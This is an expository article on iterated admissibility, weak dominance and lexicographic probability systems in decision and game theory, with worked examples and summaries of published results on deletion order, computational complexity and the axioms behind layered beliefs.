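# Iterated admissibility and lexicographic beliefs as rules for cautious choice

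## The problem of possibilities given zero probability

Admissibility is the requirement, in decision theory and game theory, that a chooser not take an option if another option never does worse and does better in at least one case. A cautious chooser, who counts every case as possible, however remote, has something to gain from the better option and nothing to lose. The standard theory of rational choice does not guarantee this caution, because it lets a chooser give some cases a probability of zero, and those cases then have no effect on how the options compare.

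Game theorists have two main tools for making the requirement precise. Iterated admissibility deletes every strategy that fails the requirement, then does the same in each smaller game that remains. A lexicographic probability system is a ranked list of beliefs in which later beliefs only break ties, so a chooser can treat a case as extremely improbable without ignoring it. The difficulty both are meant to handle appears even in a very small decision.

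### A decision with an ignored state

A decision problem has options, which are what the chooser can pick, and states, which are the ways the world might turn out. Exactly one state is true, and the chooser does not control which. A payoff is a number for how good an option's result is in a given state. The usual rule for choosing is expected utility. The chooser gives each state *s* a probability *p(s)*, with the probabilities adding up to one, and values an option *x* at

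EU(*x*) = Σ *p(s)* · *u(x, s)*,

where *u(x, s)* is the payoff of *x* in state *s* and the sum runs over all states. The option with the highest total wins.

Suppose a writer has to store a finished manuscript, and a second copy costs nothing.

| Option | Disk works | Disk fails |
|---|---|---|
| Save the manuscript in two places | 10 | 10 |
| Save the manuscript in one place | 10 | 0 |
| Save only an old draft, in two places | 6 | 6 |

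If the writer gives disk failure the probability *f*, two copies are worth 10, one copy is worth 10(1 − *f*), and the old draft is worth 6. Two copies are the best option for any positive *f*. At *f* = 0, the first two options tie at 10, so the rule lets the writer keep only one copy, even though a second has no downside.

In *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) trace this fault to events they call Savage-null, after the statistician Leonard Savage. An event is null for a chooser who is indifferent between any two options that differ only if the event happens. Under the standard axioms, the null events are exactly those with probability zero.

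Events given zero probability also leave conditional probabilities undefined. The probability of *A* given that *S* has happened is P(*A* and *S*) / P(*S*), and if P(*S*) = 0 this is zero divided by zero. In the writer's example, the gap matters if the single state in which the disk fails is split into failures that a repair shop can undo and failures that it cannot. A writer who gave both kinds zero probability beforehand has no probabilities for deciding, after a failure, whether to pay for the repair. The problem comes up constantly in games with several moves. Backward induction, which works out the last move first and reasons towards the start, requires a belief at every point where someone might have to move, including points that a player was certain play would never reach. Blume and colleagues quote the probabilist Bruno de Finetti, who in 1972 could see no justification for confining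 conditional probability to events of non-zero probability.

Expected utility has the first fault even though it satisfies the sure-thing principle, which sounds almost the same as admissibility. The sure-thing principle requires a chooser to prefer *x* to *y* overall if they like *x* at least as much as *y* given each of several events that cover every case, and strictly more given one of them. The writer does not violate this principle. Two copies have a higher *payoff* if the disk fails, but that event is null, so the writer has no *preference* between the options given that event. Blume and colleagues therefore define admissibility in terms of payoffs rather than conditional preferences.

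### Dominance, admissibility and full support

An option is strictly dominated if some other option, or some random mixture of options, does better in every state. The old draft is strictly dominated because two copies of the manuscript are better whether or not the disk works, so no belief could make it the best choice. A mixture can strictly dominate an option even when no single option does. If one option has payoffs of 10 and 0 in two states and another has payoffs of 0 and 10, tossing a fair coin between them has an expected payoff of 5 in each state, which is better than a sure 4.

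An option is weakly dominated if some other option or mixture of options never does worse and does better in at least one state. Otherwise it is admissible. The single copy is weakly dominated.

A full-support belief rules out no possibility. When there are finitely many states, it gives each one a positive probability. Under such a belief, a weakly dominated option always has lower expected utility than the option or mixture that dominates it, because the dominating choice does at least as well in every state and strictly better in at least one, which has positive probability. The converse also holds in finite problems, though it is harder to prove: every admissible option is optimal under some full-support belief. Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler (2008) start from this equivalence in *Admissibility in Games*. It means that checking admissibility, which requires only the payoffs, also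 shows whether someone who ruled nothing out could choose the option.

### From statistics to games

The requirement originated in statistics. *Abraham Wald*, a biography in the online MacTutor history of mathematics archive, describes a 1939 paper in which Wald treated testing hypotheses and estimating unknown quantities as special cases of one decision problem, and defined admissible decision rules for it. In such a problem, each state is a possible truth about where the data come from. An option is a rule for turning data into a decision, and its risk in a given state is the expected loss if that state is the true one.

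In 1947 Wald's *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* connected the two ways of judging such rules. A Bayes solution is a rule that minimises expected risk under some probability distribution over the states. Wald showed that, under weak conditions, a statistician need only consider Bayes solutions, because for any other rule there is a Bayes solution whose risk is no greater in any state. A Bayes solution can still be inadmissible if its distribution gives some states zero probability, because the risk in those states is then not counted. This is the writer's mistake again. Blume and colleagues point to work from the early 1950s in which statisticians were already struggling with this mismatch between Bayes solutions and admissible rules.

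Wald (1950) then recast the statistician's problem as a two-person zero-sum game in *Statistical Decision Functions*, which includes a section on admissible strategies. Blume and colleagues cite Luce and Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957) for the general criterion that nobody should choose a weakly dominated action. Luce and Raiffa also examined the deletion of strategies in rounds, but Samuelson (1991) notes in *Dominated Strategies and Common Knowledge* that they did not discuss what happens when players know that the others avoid weakly dominated strategies.

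### Ann and Bob

In a game, the other player's strategies take the place of the states. The definitions stay the same, but the uncertainty is of a different kind because an opponent, unlike a failing disk, usually acts for a reason.

Ann chooses U or D, and Bob simultaneously chooses L or R. Each cell shows Ann's payoff first and Bob's second.

| | Bob plays L | Bob plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays U | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
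| Ann plays D | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Bob gets 1 from L whatever Ann does. He gets 1 from R if she plays U and 0 if she plays D, so L weakly dominates R. Ann has no dominated strategy, because U is better against L and D is better against R. But if she can count on Bob to avoid R, only U makes sense for her, so two steps of reasoning lead to U and L.

The problem arises at the second step. Let *q* be the probability Bob gives to D, and *r* the probability Ann gives to R. For Bob, L is worth 1 and R is worth 1 − *q*. If he is cautious, *q* is positive, so he plays L. For Ann, U is worth 1 − *r* and D is worth *r*. If she is cautious too, *r* has to be positive, but if she is also certain that Bob is cautious, *r* has to be zero, which is a contradiction.

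This is the inclusion-exclusion problem, a name that Ziegler and Zuazo-Garin (2019), in *Strategic Cautiousness as an Expression of Robustness to Ambiguity*, associate with the work of Samuelson, whose working paper became a journal article in 1992. Caution requires Ann to include R among the things Bob might do, but trust in Bob's caution requires her to exclude it. She cannot just drop the trust, because caution alone allows her to think R quite likely, and she would play D at any *r* above one half.

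Samuelson shows that the conflict can become a contradiction. Suppose it is common knowledge (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end) that both players choose only strategies that are not weakly dominated, given what the other might still do. If Bob can only choose L, Ann can only choose U. But against U, L and R both give Bob a payoff of 1, so R is no longer dominated and must be allowed too. If Bob might choose R, D is a sensible choice for Ann again, but once she might choose D, R is dominated and must be excluded. Allowing Bob only R fails as well, because Ann would choose D and Bob would then prefer L. Samuelson, who uses this game with the players' roles swapped, proves that no assignment of strategies to the two players satisfies the assumption.

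That proof depends on requiring each player's set to contain *every* strategy that survives the dominance test. If this requirement is relaxed, U for Ann with L for Bob is stable, because neither strategy is dominated. Samuelson considers relaxing it but decides against it, because admissibility would then explain why L is in Bob's set but not why R is missing. One could answer that admissibility ruled out R one round earlier, when D was still possible. Iterated admissibility works on that basis, so a deleted strategy stays deleted even after the reason for deleting it has gone. Samuelson regards this as one of the puzzles about the procedure. It does not arise for strict dominance, since a strategy that is worse in every case remains worse when some of the cases are removed.

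Samuelson leaves open whether to give up admissibility or common knowledge, but leans towards reconsidering common knowledge, because admissibility has the stronger intuitive appeal.

### Why not give everything a positive probability?

The obvious solution is to require every possibility to have a positive probability. If Ann sets *r* at 0.01, U is worth 0.99 to her and D is worth 0.01, so she plays U, having given R a little weight. Blume and colleagues grant that ruling out null events secures admissibility and gives a defined belief after every event, but they find the method too restrictive for two reasons.

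A rule against zero probabilities can exclude every Nash equilibrium of a game. In a Nash equilibrium each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's, and in a pure-strategy equilibrium neither player randomises, so each is certain of what the other will do. The only pure-strategy equilibrium between Ann and Bob is U with L, and the beliefs behind it are *q* = 0 and *r* = 0, both of which the rule forbids. Letting the players randomise does not remove the conflict in this game. If Ann played D with any positive probability, Bob would strictly prefer L, and then she would strictly prefer U. Ann therefore plays U for certain in every equilibrium, and Bob gives D zero probability. The theorist also cannot delete the improbable strategies from the table in advance because, as Blume and colleagues note, which strategies are improbable depends on the equilibrium under consideration.

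The other reason is that if every state has a positive probability, the odds between any two states are finite, so a large enough gain in one outweighs a loss in the other. If Ann's payoff from D against R rises to 1,000 and all other payoffs stay the same, L still weakly dominates R for Bob. But at *r* = 0.01, Ann's expected payoff is now 10 from D and 0.99 from U, so she chooses D, betting on Bob making a mistake. She prefers D whenever *r* exceeds 1/1,001. For any positive *r*, a large enough payoff from D against R would make her choose D.

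How serious this complaint is depends on what *r* stands for. If it is an estimate of how often people in Bob's position slip, taking the bet may well be right, and a theory that ruled it out would be a poor one. The complaint is stronger if Ann has no such estimate and gives R a positive probability only to avoid dismissing it. Then 0.01 is arbitrary, and 0.0001 would have served her caution just as well, yet with a prize of 1,000 the two values lead to opposite choices.

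Ann seems to need a way to take R into account without weighing it against L. Brandenburger and colleagues do this by placing R in a later layer of a ranked belief. Ziegler and Zuazo-Garin instead give her several beliefs at once, one that includes R and one that leaves it out.

The practical question is whether such rules can guide an agent that learns its goal from people who make mistakes. The agent would have to rely on what those people tell it while still allowing for cases where they are wrong.

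## Finding weakly dominated options and removing them in rounds

In the manuscript example, one other option weakly dominates the single copy, so the dominance is easy to see in the table. If only a random mixture dominates an option, inspecting the table is not enough, because even two options can be mixed in infinitely many proportions.

### A test for one option

A market trader has room in the van for only one kind of stock. It may rain, it may be sunny, or the organisers may cancel the market and pay every stallholder 1.

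| Stock | Rain | Sun | Cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Sun hats | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Magazines | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Umbrellas do worse than magazines in the sun, and hats do worse in the rain, so neither dominates magazines. If the trader picks umbrellas with probability *p* and hats with probability 1 − *p*, the expected payoff is 6*p* in rain, 4(1 − *p*) in sun and 1 if the market is cancelled. This is at least as good as magazines in rain when *p* is at least 1/3, and in sun when *p* is at most 3/4. Every mixture with *p* between 1/3 and 3/4, inclusive, therefore weakly dominates magazines. None strictly dominates magazines, because all three options tie if the market is cancelled.

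Conitzer and Sandholm (2005), in *Complexity of (Iterated) Dominance*, turn this search into a linear programme, which is a problem of maximising or minimising a weighted sum under linear constraints. To test an option *x**, give each other option *x* a probability *p(x)* so as to

maximise Σₛ [ Σₓ *p(x)* · *u(x, s)* − *u(x\*, s)* ]

subject to Σₓ *p(x)* · *u(x, s)* ≥ *u(x\*, s)* in every state *s*, with the probabilities non-negative and adding up to one.

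The square bracket is the mixture's advantage over *x** in state *s*. The constraints require every advantage to be at least zero, so the total is positive exactly when at least one advantage is positive. A positive optimum therefore means that *x** is weakly dominated, and the solution is a mixture that dominates it. If the optimum is zero, or if no mixture meets the constraints, *x** is admissible. For magazines the total is (6*p* − 2) + (4(1 − *p*) − 1) + 0 = 2*p* + 1, which reaches its maximum of 2.5 at *p* = 3/4, the largest value the constraints allow.

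A linear programme cannot contain strict inequalities, so Conitzer and Sandholm test for strict dominance indirectly. They add a constant to make all payoffs positive, drop the requirement that the weights add up to one, and look for the smallest total weight that still matches *x** in every state. If that total is below one, the leftover weight can go to any option and will raise the payoff in every state, so *x** is strictly dominated. For magazines the smallest total is exactly one, because of the tie when the market is cancelled.

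A dominating mixture is better only in expectation. If the coin lands on umbrellas and the sun shines, the trader earns 0 instead of the 1 that magazines would have brought. The case for dropping magazines therefore rests on the assumption that the payoffs already reflect the trader's attitude to risk. Dominance by a single option doesn't require this assumption, which is one reason Conitzer and Sandholm give for preferring mixtures of as few options as possible.

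### The full-support lemma

Magazines illustrate the link between admissibility and full-support beliefs. Let rain have probability *r* and sun probability *n*. Magazines are at least as good as umbrellas only if *n* ≥ 4*r*, and at least as good as hats only if 2*r* ≥ 3*n*. Both conditions hold only if *r* and *n* are zero, so the only belief that makes magazines optimal is certainty that there will be no market.

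The harder half of the lemma, that every admissible option is optimal under some full-support belief, follows from the linear programme. Allow the mixture to include *x** itself. This does not change the verdict, and it ensures that at least one mixture meets the constraints, namely *x** with probability one, whose total advantage is zero. If *x** is admissible, no mixture does better, so the optimum is zero. The duality theorem of linear programming then guarantees a number λ(*s*) ≥ 0 for each state such that

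Σₛ (1 + λ(*s*)) · [ *u(x, s)* − *u(x\*, s)* ] ≤ 0 for every option *x*.

Dividing each weight 1 + λ(*s*) by the sum of all the weights turns them into probabilities. Every weight is at least 1, so every probability is positive. The inequality implies that no option has a higher expected payoff than *x** under this belief.

Brandenburger and colleagues state the lemma for any part of a game's table. If the opponent is limited to a set *Y* of strategies, a strategy is admissible against *Y* exactly when it is optimal under a belief that gives positive probability to every strategy in *Y* and no others. Each round of deletion applies the lemma to a smaller *Y*.

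Admissibility usually leaves more than one option. The trader can drop magazines but still has to choose between umbrellas, which are better if *r* is more than two thirds of *n*, and hats, which are better if it is less. Full-support beliefs of both kinds exist, and admissibility gives no reason to prefer one kind to the other. Which options are admissible also depends on which states are listed. An option that is uniquely best in some state is always admissible, however far-fetched that state is, so adding states can leave a cautious chooser with fewer options to rule out. For example, if the trader added a state in which a celebrity visits and only magazines sell, magazines would become admissible.

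### Deleting in rounds

In a game, the list of states can shrink, because the opponent's own dominated strategies are candidates for removal. Brandenburger and colleagues define the rounds as follows for each player *i*:

- *S*₀ⁱ is the set of all of player *i*'s strategies.
- *S*ₘ₊₁ⁱ is the set of strategies in *S*ₘⁱ that are admissible in the game in which every player *j* is limited to *S*ₘʲ.

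Each round removes all players' weakly dominated strategies at the same time, and the next round starts from the smaller table. A strategy is iteratively admissible if it remains after every round, meaning that it belongs to *S*ₘⁱ for every *m*.

In a finite game the process must stop, because every round except the last removes at least one strategy. It also never removes all of a player's strategies. Under any belief that gives positive probability to each of the opponent's remaining strategies, at least one of the player's finitely many remaining strategies is optimal, and by the lemma that strategy is admissible and stays. With *K* strategies in total and *N* players, at most *K* − *N* rounds can delete anything.

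For example, suppose two sellers each name a price of 1, 2, 3 or 4 for the same item, which costs them nothing. A single buyer takes the lower price, and if the prices are equal, each seller makes the sale with probability one half. The table gives a seller's expected payoff.

| Own price | Rival asks 4 | Rival asks 3 | Rival asks 2 | Rival asks 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
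| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the first round, 3 weakly dominates 4. The other prices stay because each is the only best reply to some price: 3 to a rival asking 4, 2 to a rival asking 3, and 1 to a rival asking 1. Removing 4 for both sellers deletes the first column, which was the only case in which 3 did better than 2, so 2 weakly dominates 3 in the second round. In the third round, only 2 and 1 are left. They tie against a rival asking 2, but 1 does better against a rival asking 1, so 2 is removed. Both sellers ask 1 and expect 0.5 each, although they would have expected 2 each if both had asked 4.

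A deleted strategy has no influence on later rounds, even as a tie-breaker. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2019) show a drawback of this in *Comprehensive Rationalizability*, using the following game, where Ann chooses the row and Bob the column.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 4, 0 | 4, 1 | 0, 2 |
| y | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 4, 2 |
| z | 3, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |

Bob's *a* is strictly dominated, so the first round removes it. Against *b* and *c*, Ann's *z* has the same expected payoff as a fair coin toss between *x* and *y*, so nothing dominates it, and iterated admissibility stops with six cells left. But *z* is optimal only if Ann thinks *b* and *c* are equally likely, in which case all three of her strategies tie. If she breaks the tie by considering what she would get if Bob played *a* after all, *x* beats *z* by 4 to 3. With *z* gone, Bob prefers *c*, and Ann then prefers *y*. Heifetz and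 colleagues build a procedure on this idea that demotes rejected strategies instead of deleting them. It gives the same answer as iterated admissibility in many economic applications, but in general neither answer contains the other. A chooser who rules nothing out has a good reason to keep *a* for breaking ties, so iterated admissibility makes less use of caution here than it could.

### When the order of deletion matters

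The definition of the rounds removes every dominated strategy at once. Someone who removed them one at a time could end up elsewhere, as in this game:

| | Bob plays L | Bob plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays T | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann plays M | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Ann plays B | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Ann's strategy M weakly dominates both T and B, and neither of Bob's strategies is weakly dominated at first. If we remove T first, R is as good as L for Bob against M and better against B, so we remove L next. Ann's M and B then tie, and she gets 2 while Bob gets 1. If we remove B first, L weakly dominates R, and after we remove R both players get 1. If we remove T and B together, Bob gets 1 from either strategy against M, so both L and R remain. Ann then gets 1 if he plays L and 2 if he plays R.

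The order of deletion sometimes has less serious effects. In a two-by-three game given by Conitzer and Sandholm, it determines which of the row player's strategies survives, but both players get 1 whichever it is.

Strict dominance does not have this problem in finite games. Apt (2010), in *Direct Proofs of Order Independence*, attributes the difference to hereditarity, which means that a dominated strategy left in the table while other dominated strategies are removed is still dominated afterwards. Suppose *y* strictly dominates *x*. If *y* is itself strictly dominated, the strategy that dominates *y* also dominates *x*, and in a finite game this chain must end at an undominated strategy, which cannot be deleted in this round. Removing some of the opponent's strategies also preserves strict dominance. When the dominating strategy is a mixture, Apt replaces any deleted strategy in it with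 the strategy or mixture that dominated the deleted one.

Because of hereditarity, someone who deletes only some of the dominated strategies can delete the rest in the next step and reach the same table as someone who deleted them all at once. Apt then uses Newman's Lemma, which applies to any process that always stops and in which two different steps from the same point can always be followed by further steps to a common point. All routes through such a process from the same starting point end at the same point.

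A weakly dominated option can stop being dominated when one of the opponent's options is removed. Suppose M weakly dominates B only because M does better against the opponent's option L. Once L is removed, M and B tie, so B is no longer weakly dominated.

Marx and Swinkels (1997), in *Order independence for iterated weak dominance*, identify a large class of games in which the order does not matter. The condition for belonging to it, as Østerdal (2003), in *Iterated weak dominance and subgame dominance*, states it, is that for every player *i*, any two of *i*'s strategies *r* and *t*, and any choice *s* by the others,

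if *uᵢ(r, s)* = *uᵢ(t, s)*, then *uⱼ(r, s)* = *uⱼ(t, s)* for every player *j*.

In words, if switching between two strategies makes no difference to the player who switches, it makes no difference to anyone. The game with T, M and B violates this, because when Ann plays M, Bob is indifferent between L and R, but Ann gets 1 from one and 2 from the other. Under the condition, any two complete sequences of deletions leave the same game, apart from the names of the strategies and any strategies that duplicate each other's payoffs. Østerdal proves this for dominance by single strategies. He shows that after *k* rounds of incomplete deletion, at most *k* further rounds lead to a game equivalent to the one that *k* rounds of simultaneous deletion would leave.

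Every two-player game in which the players' interests are exactly opposed meets the condition, since a tie for one is a tie for the other. Østerdal also gives a short proof of Ewerhart's result that, when the players in such a game move in turn and see every move, *n* − 1 rounds are enough for a game with *n* possible outcomes. Chess has three possible outcomes, so two rounds would be enough in principle.

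The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The price game violates it, because a seller facing a price of 2 earns 1 by asking either 1 or 2, while the rival earns 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Yet every order of deletion in that game ends with both sellers asking 1. A price of 3 cannot be deleted while the rival might ask 4, because it is the only best reply to 4. For the same reason, 2 cannot be deleted while the rival might ask 3. The price of 1 is never deleted, because it is the only best reply to 1. Each higher price can therefore eventually be deleted, because a price that dominates it is still available.

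For games outside the class, the usual remedy is to require simultaneous deletion, which gives a single answer by definition. Bicchieri and Schulte (1996), in *Common Reasoning About Admissibility*, argue that shared reasoning about admissibility requires this rule. They are answering the objection that it is only a convention, and that other orders of deletion would give different answers with equal authority. Their case is strong for the first round. If we delete T and keep B, Bob has to treat one of Ann's strategies as impossible and the other as possible, even though M weakly dominates both. That order also lets B survive to the end, whereas simultaneous deletion removes every strategy that is weakly dominated in the original game in its first round. The argument from B's survival does not extend to later rounds, because a strategy deleted there was admissible in the original game. The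 order of deletion also partly determines which of the opponent's strategies it is tested against.

### One weak round, then strict rounds

Dekel and Fudenberg (1990), in *Rational Behavior with Payoff Uncertainty*, defend a procedure that deletes all weakly dominated strategies in the first round, as iterated admissibility does, but only strictly dominated ones after that. Their reason is that players are seldom certain of each other's payoffs.

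Doubt about Bob's payoffs does not affect the first round, because Ann knows her own payoffs and can avoid her weakly dominated strategies whatever she thinks of Bob. In the second round, she has to rely on Bob not choosing his weakly dominated strategies. If there is a small chance that his payoffs differ from what she supposed, there is a small chance that he will choose one of them. If that chance is small enough, it cannot reverse a strict preference, but it can still break a tie in either direction.

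In the price game, one round of deleting weakly dominated prices removes 4. Asking 2 with probability 3/4 and 1 with probability 1/4 then strictly dominates asking 3. Against rival prices of 3, 2 and 1, the mixture has expected payoffs of 1.75, 1 and 0.125, while asking 3 earns 1.5, 0 and 0. Prices 2 and 1 earn the same against a rival asking 2, so neither strictly dominates the other, and the procedure stops with both remaining. Iterated admissibility would also delete 2.

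Dekel and Fudenberg model the doubt by letting each player be one of two types. A "sane" player has the payoffs in the table, and a "crazy" one is indifferent between all outcomes. Suppose two sellers, Ann and Bob, are both sane with probability 0.99, and the probability that only Ann is sane is 0.005, as is the probability that only Bob is. If Ann is sane, the probability that Bob is also sane is 0.99/0.995, or 198/199. Suppose she expects a sane Bob to ask 2 and a crazy Bob to pick any of the four prices with equal probability. Against a sane Bob, asking 1 or 2 pays her 1. Against a crazy Bob, asking 2 pays 1.25 on average and asking 1 pays 0.875, so she asks 2. Bob can reason in the same way, so both keep asking 2 however close the probability of sanity is to one. If Ann instead thought a crazy Bob would nearly always ask 1, she would ask 1. The original table doesn't determine how a crazy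 player behaves, so an analyst cannot exclude either price.

They prove that a combination of strategies survives one round of removing weakly dominated strategies, followed by rounds of removing strictly dominated ones, if and only if it is the limit of combinations that survive full iterated admissibility in a sequence of games with smaller and smaller doubts of this kind. They note that Börgers extended the argument to any situation in which it is almost common knowledge that players avoid weakly dominated strategies, whatever the source of the doubt.

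The result still depends on how one models the doubt. Dekel and Fudenberg assume that players learn their own payoffs and receive no private information about anyone else's. They remark that if players could have such information, even the single round of removing weakly dominated options would no longer be justified, leaving only iterated strict dominance. Frick and Romm, in *Rational behavior under correlated uncertainty*, find that the justification is very sensitive to the form of the uncertainty in Bayesian games, where players have private information before they choose.

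The more cautious procedure also predicts less. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. When the game is repeated a known number of times, no Nash equilibrium involves cooperation, but Dekel and Fudenberg's procedure allows it. This seems acceptable when the other players' aims are uncertain, because the extra precision of the later weak rounds depends on assuming there is no such uncertainty. The game between Ann and Bob that introduced the inclusion-exclusion problem needs no later weak rounds, because the first weak round removes R, and U is then strictly better than D.

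### How much computation the rounds need

A computer can carry out simultaneous deletion in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the table. Each test is a linear programme, which can itself be solved in polynomial time. Every round tests each remaining strategy once, and there are never more rounds than strategies.

The problem becomes hard when strategies can be removed in any order and we want to know whether some order removes a particular one. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this problem is NP-complete, even with two players and payoffs of only 0 and 1. Checking a proposed sequence of deletions is easy, but a fast general method for finding one would also solve a huge family of other problems with no known fast method.

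Their proof translates satisfiability, the problem of setting variables to true or false so that every clause on a list holds, into a game. For each variable, the row player has two strategies; deleting the first stands for "true" and deleting the second stands for "false". The first can be deleted only when a certain column strategy *t* has been deleted and another, *t*′, remains. The second can be deleted only when *t*′ has been deleted and *t* remains. No order of deletion allows both, so choosing an order amounts to choosing a truth value for every variable. The target strategy can be deleted only if those choices make every clause hold.

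Deciding whether some order of removal leaves each player with a single strategy is also NP-complete. Gilboa, Kalai and Zemel had already shown this for dominance by single strategies, using payoffs from 0 to 8. Conitzer and Sandholm's version uses only 0 and 1 and also covers dominance by mixtures, because with those two payoffs any strategy that a mixture weakly dominates is also weakly dominated by a single strategy.

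These results are about searching through orders of elimination, so they do not count against iterated admissibility, which fixes the order in advance. Iterated strict dominance needs no such search because every order gives the same answer. But Conitzer and Sandholm find that it also becomes hard if a dominating mixture may use at most three strategies. Requiring a simple reason for each deletion can thus make the overall problem much harder. *The Complexity of Iterated Strategy Elimination* (2009) shows that in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, polynomial time is enough to decide whether weak dominance can eliminate a strategy.

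A running time that is polynomial in the size of the table can still be long when there are many players, because *N* players with *A* actions each produce a table of *A*ᴺ cells. In *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games*, Wang, Kong and colleagues (2022) consider players who do not have the table and learn payoffs only by playing and observing noisy results. In the worst case, the number of trials needed to decide whether one action survives iterated strict dominance, even approximately, grows in proportion to *A*ᴺ⁻¹, because a test of dominance has to cover every combination of the others' actions. With ten players and ten actions each, there are a billion such combinations. Wang and colleagues avoid testing every action by looking for just one combination of actions that survives up to a chosen tolerance. They start from any combination and repeatedly replace each player's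 action with the best reply to the others' previous actions. After as many repetitions as there are rounds of deletion, the resulting combination survives to within that tolerance with high probability.

### Infinite games

When players have infinitely many strategies, deletion can leave none. Suppose Ann names a whole number and receives that number as her payoff. Every choice is strictly dominated by the next number up, so deleting all dominated strategies in the first round leaves nothing. If she instead deletes every number except 7, then 7 survives because no remaining number dominates it, and she could keep any other number in the same way. The result can therefore depend on the order of deletion even under strict dominance. Apt's argument fails here because it requires a chain of better and better strategies to end.

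The full-support lemma also needs changing, since no belief can give positive probability to every point in a continuous range. *Iterated elimination procedures* gives conditions under which the order of elimination does not matter in both finite and infinite games. These conditions draw on boundedness, an idea Jackson introduced in 1992, which is roughly that every dominated strategy is dominated by an undominated one.

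The options that survive in an infinite game can also be very different from those that survive in the finite games that approximate it. If the two sellers could name any whole number of cents from 1 to 400, deletion would take 399 rounds and leave both asking one cent. If they can name any real number from 0 to 4, the first round removes 0, which never earns anything, and 4, which a price of 3 dominates. Deletion then stops with every price strictly between 0 and 4 remaining, because the rival might ask very slightly more than any such price, and no other price or mixture does as well against all such rivals.

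## Ranking options with layered probabilities

Ann needed a way to keep R in mind without weighing it against L. A lexicographic probability system (LPS) allows this by replacing her single probability distribution with a ranked list of distributions, called layers, *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and so on, all over the same states. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements*, suggest thinking of the first, or primary, layer as the chooser's main theory of how things stand and the next as a secondary theory.

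To evaluate an option, the chooser works out its expected payoff once for each layer:

EUₖ(*x*) = Σ *pₖ(s)* · *u(x, s)*.

The result is a list of numbers for each option. The chooser compares two lists as a dictionary orders words, by finding the first place where they differ, and prefers the option with the higher number there, whatever comes later. If the lists are identical, the chooser is indifferent.

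Suppose Ann's primary layer gives L probability one and her second layer gives R probability one. U then has the list (1, 0) and D has (0, 1), so she plays U. If the payoff from D against R rises to 1,000, D's list becomes (0, 1,000) and she still plays U. Bob can put U in his primary layer and D in his second. His list is (1, 1) for L and (1, 0) for R, so he plays L. Neither player has ruled out any strategy, yet each is certain in the primary layer of what the other will do. The equilibrium of U with L is therefore compatible with caution, although it was not when every strategy needed an ordinary positive probability.

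### A bet on a die

Blume and colleagues illustrate the rule with a die that could come to rest on one of its 6 faces, 12 edges or 8 corners. The chooser's primary layer gives each face a probability of 1/6, and the second layer gives each edge 1/12. One bet pays *v* dollars if face 1 comes up. The other pays 1 dollar if face 2 comes up or if the die rests on any edge. If payoffs are simply dollars, the lists are

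- (*v*/6, 0) for the bet on face 1
- (1/6, 1) for the bet on face 2 or an edge.

No value of *v* makes the chooser indifferent between the two bets. If *v* is more than 1, even slightly, the bet on face 1 wins in the primary layer, and if *v* is less than 1, it loses there. If *v* is exactly 1, the bets tie in the primary layer and the edges break the tie in favour of the other bet.

Ordinary expected utility always has a break-even prize in a case like this. If the edges had a total probability of 1 per cent and each face had 16.5 per cent, the two bets would be equally good at *v* = 0.175/0.165, or about 1.06 dollars, so the price of the edges would be about 6 cents. In the layered version the edges have no price, because any extra money on a face, however little, outweighs them.

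With these two layers, the corners are still null in Savage's sense, so the chooser would not care whether a bet also paid a million dollars for a corner. A third layer that gives each corner probability 1/8 changes this. The LPS then has full support, meaning that every state has positive probability in at least one layer.

### Which axiom gives way

The standard theory derives probabilities and payoffs from a chooser's preferences. Blume and colleagues start from Anscombe and Aumann's version, in which an option may yield a lottery in each state, so a chooser can mix any two options using known odds. This version's axioms are as follows.

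- **Order:** the chooser can compare any two options, and the comparisons are consistent, so that preferring *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* means preferring *x* to *z*.
- **Independence:** mixing *x* and *y* with the same third option, at the same odds, does not change which is better.
- **Non-triviality:** the chooser strictly prefers some option to some other.
- **Archimedean axiom:** if *x* is better than *y* and *y* is better than *z*, a mixture of *x* and *z* with enough weight on *x* beats *y*, and one with enough weight on *z* is worse than *y*.
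- **State independence:** the chooser ranks prizes in the same way in every state that is not null.

The die bets violate the Archimedean axiom. The chooser prefers 2 dollars on face 1 to the bet on face 2 or an edge, and prefers that bet to 1 dollar on face 1. The axiom therefore requires some mixture of the 2-dollar and 1-dollar bets to be worse than the middle bet. But if the mixture gives the 2-dollar bet any positive chance α, its expected payoff in the primary layer is (1 + α)/6. This is more than the middle bet's 1/6, so every such mixture is better.

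In *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989) report an argument that the axiom has less to recommend it than the others, and that theorists may have assumed it more for mathematical convenience than because people behave that way. In their example of choice without the axiom, an investor might first minimise the chance of bankruptcy and consider expected wealth only when two portfolios tie on that. This investor has ranked *utilities*, since avoiding ruin ranks above any amount of money.

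An LPS keeps a weakened Archimedean axiom, which applies only to options that differ in a single state. Within any one state, then, no prize is infinitely better than another. An LPS therefore has ranked beliefs but a single payoff scale.

State independence, by contrast, is strengthened to require that the chooser rank prizes the same way in *every* state. Non-triviality ensures that the chooser cares about the difference between some prizes in at least one state, and the stronger axiom extends this to all the others, so no state can be null.

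Blume and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy the revised axioms exactly when the dictionary rule generates them from some payoff function and some full-support LPS. With the original, weaker form of state independence, the same result holds except that the LPS may leave some states out of every layer.

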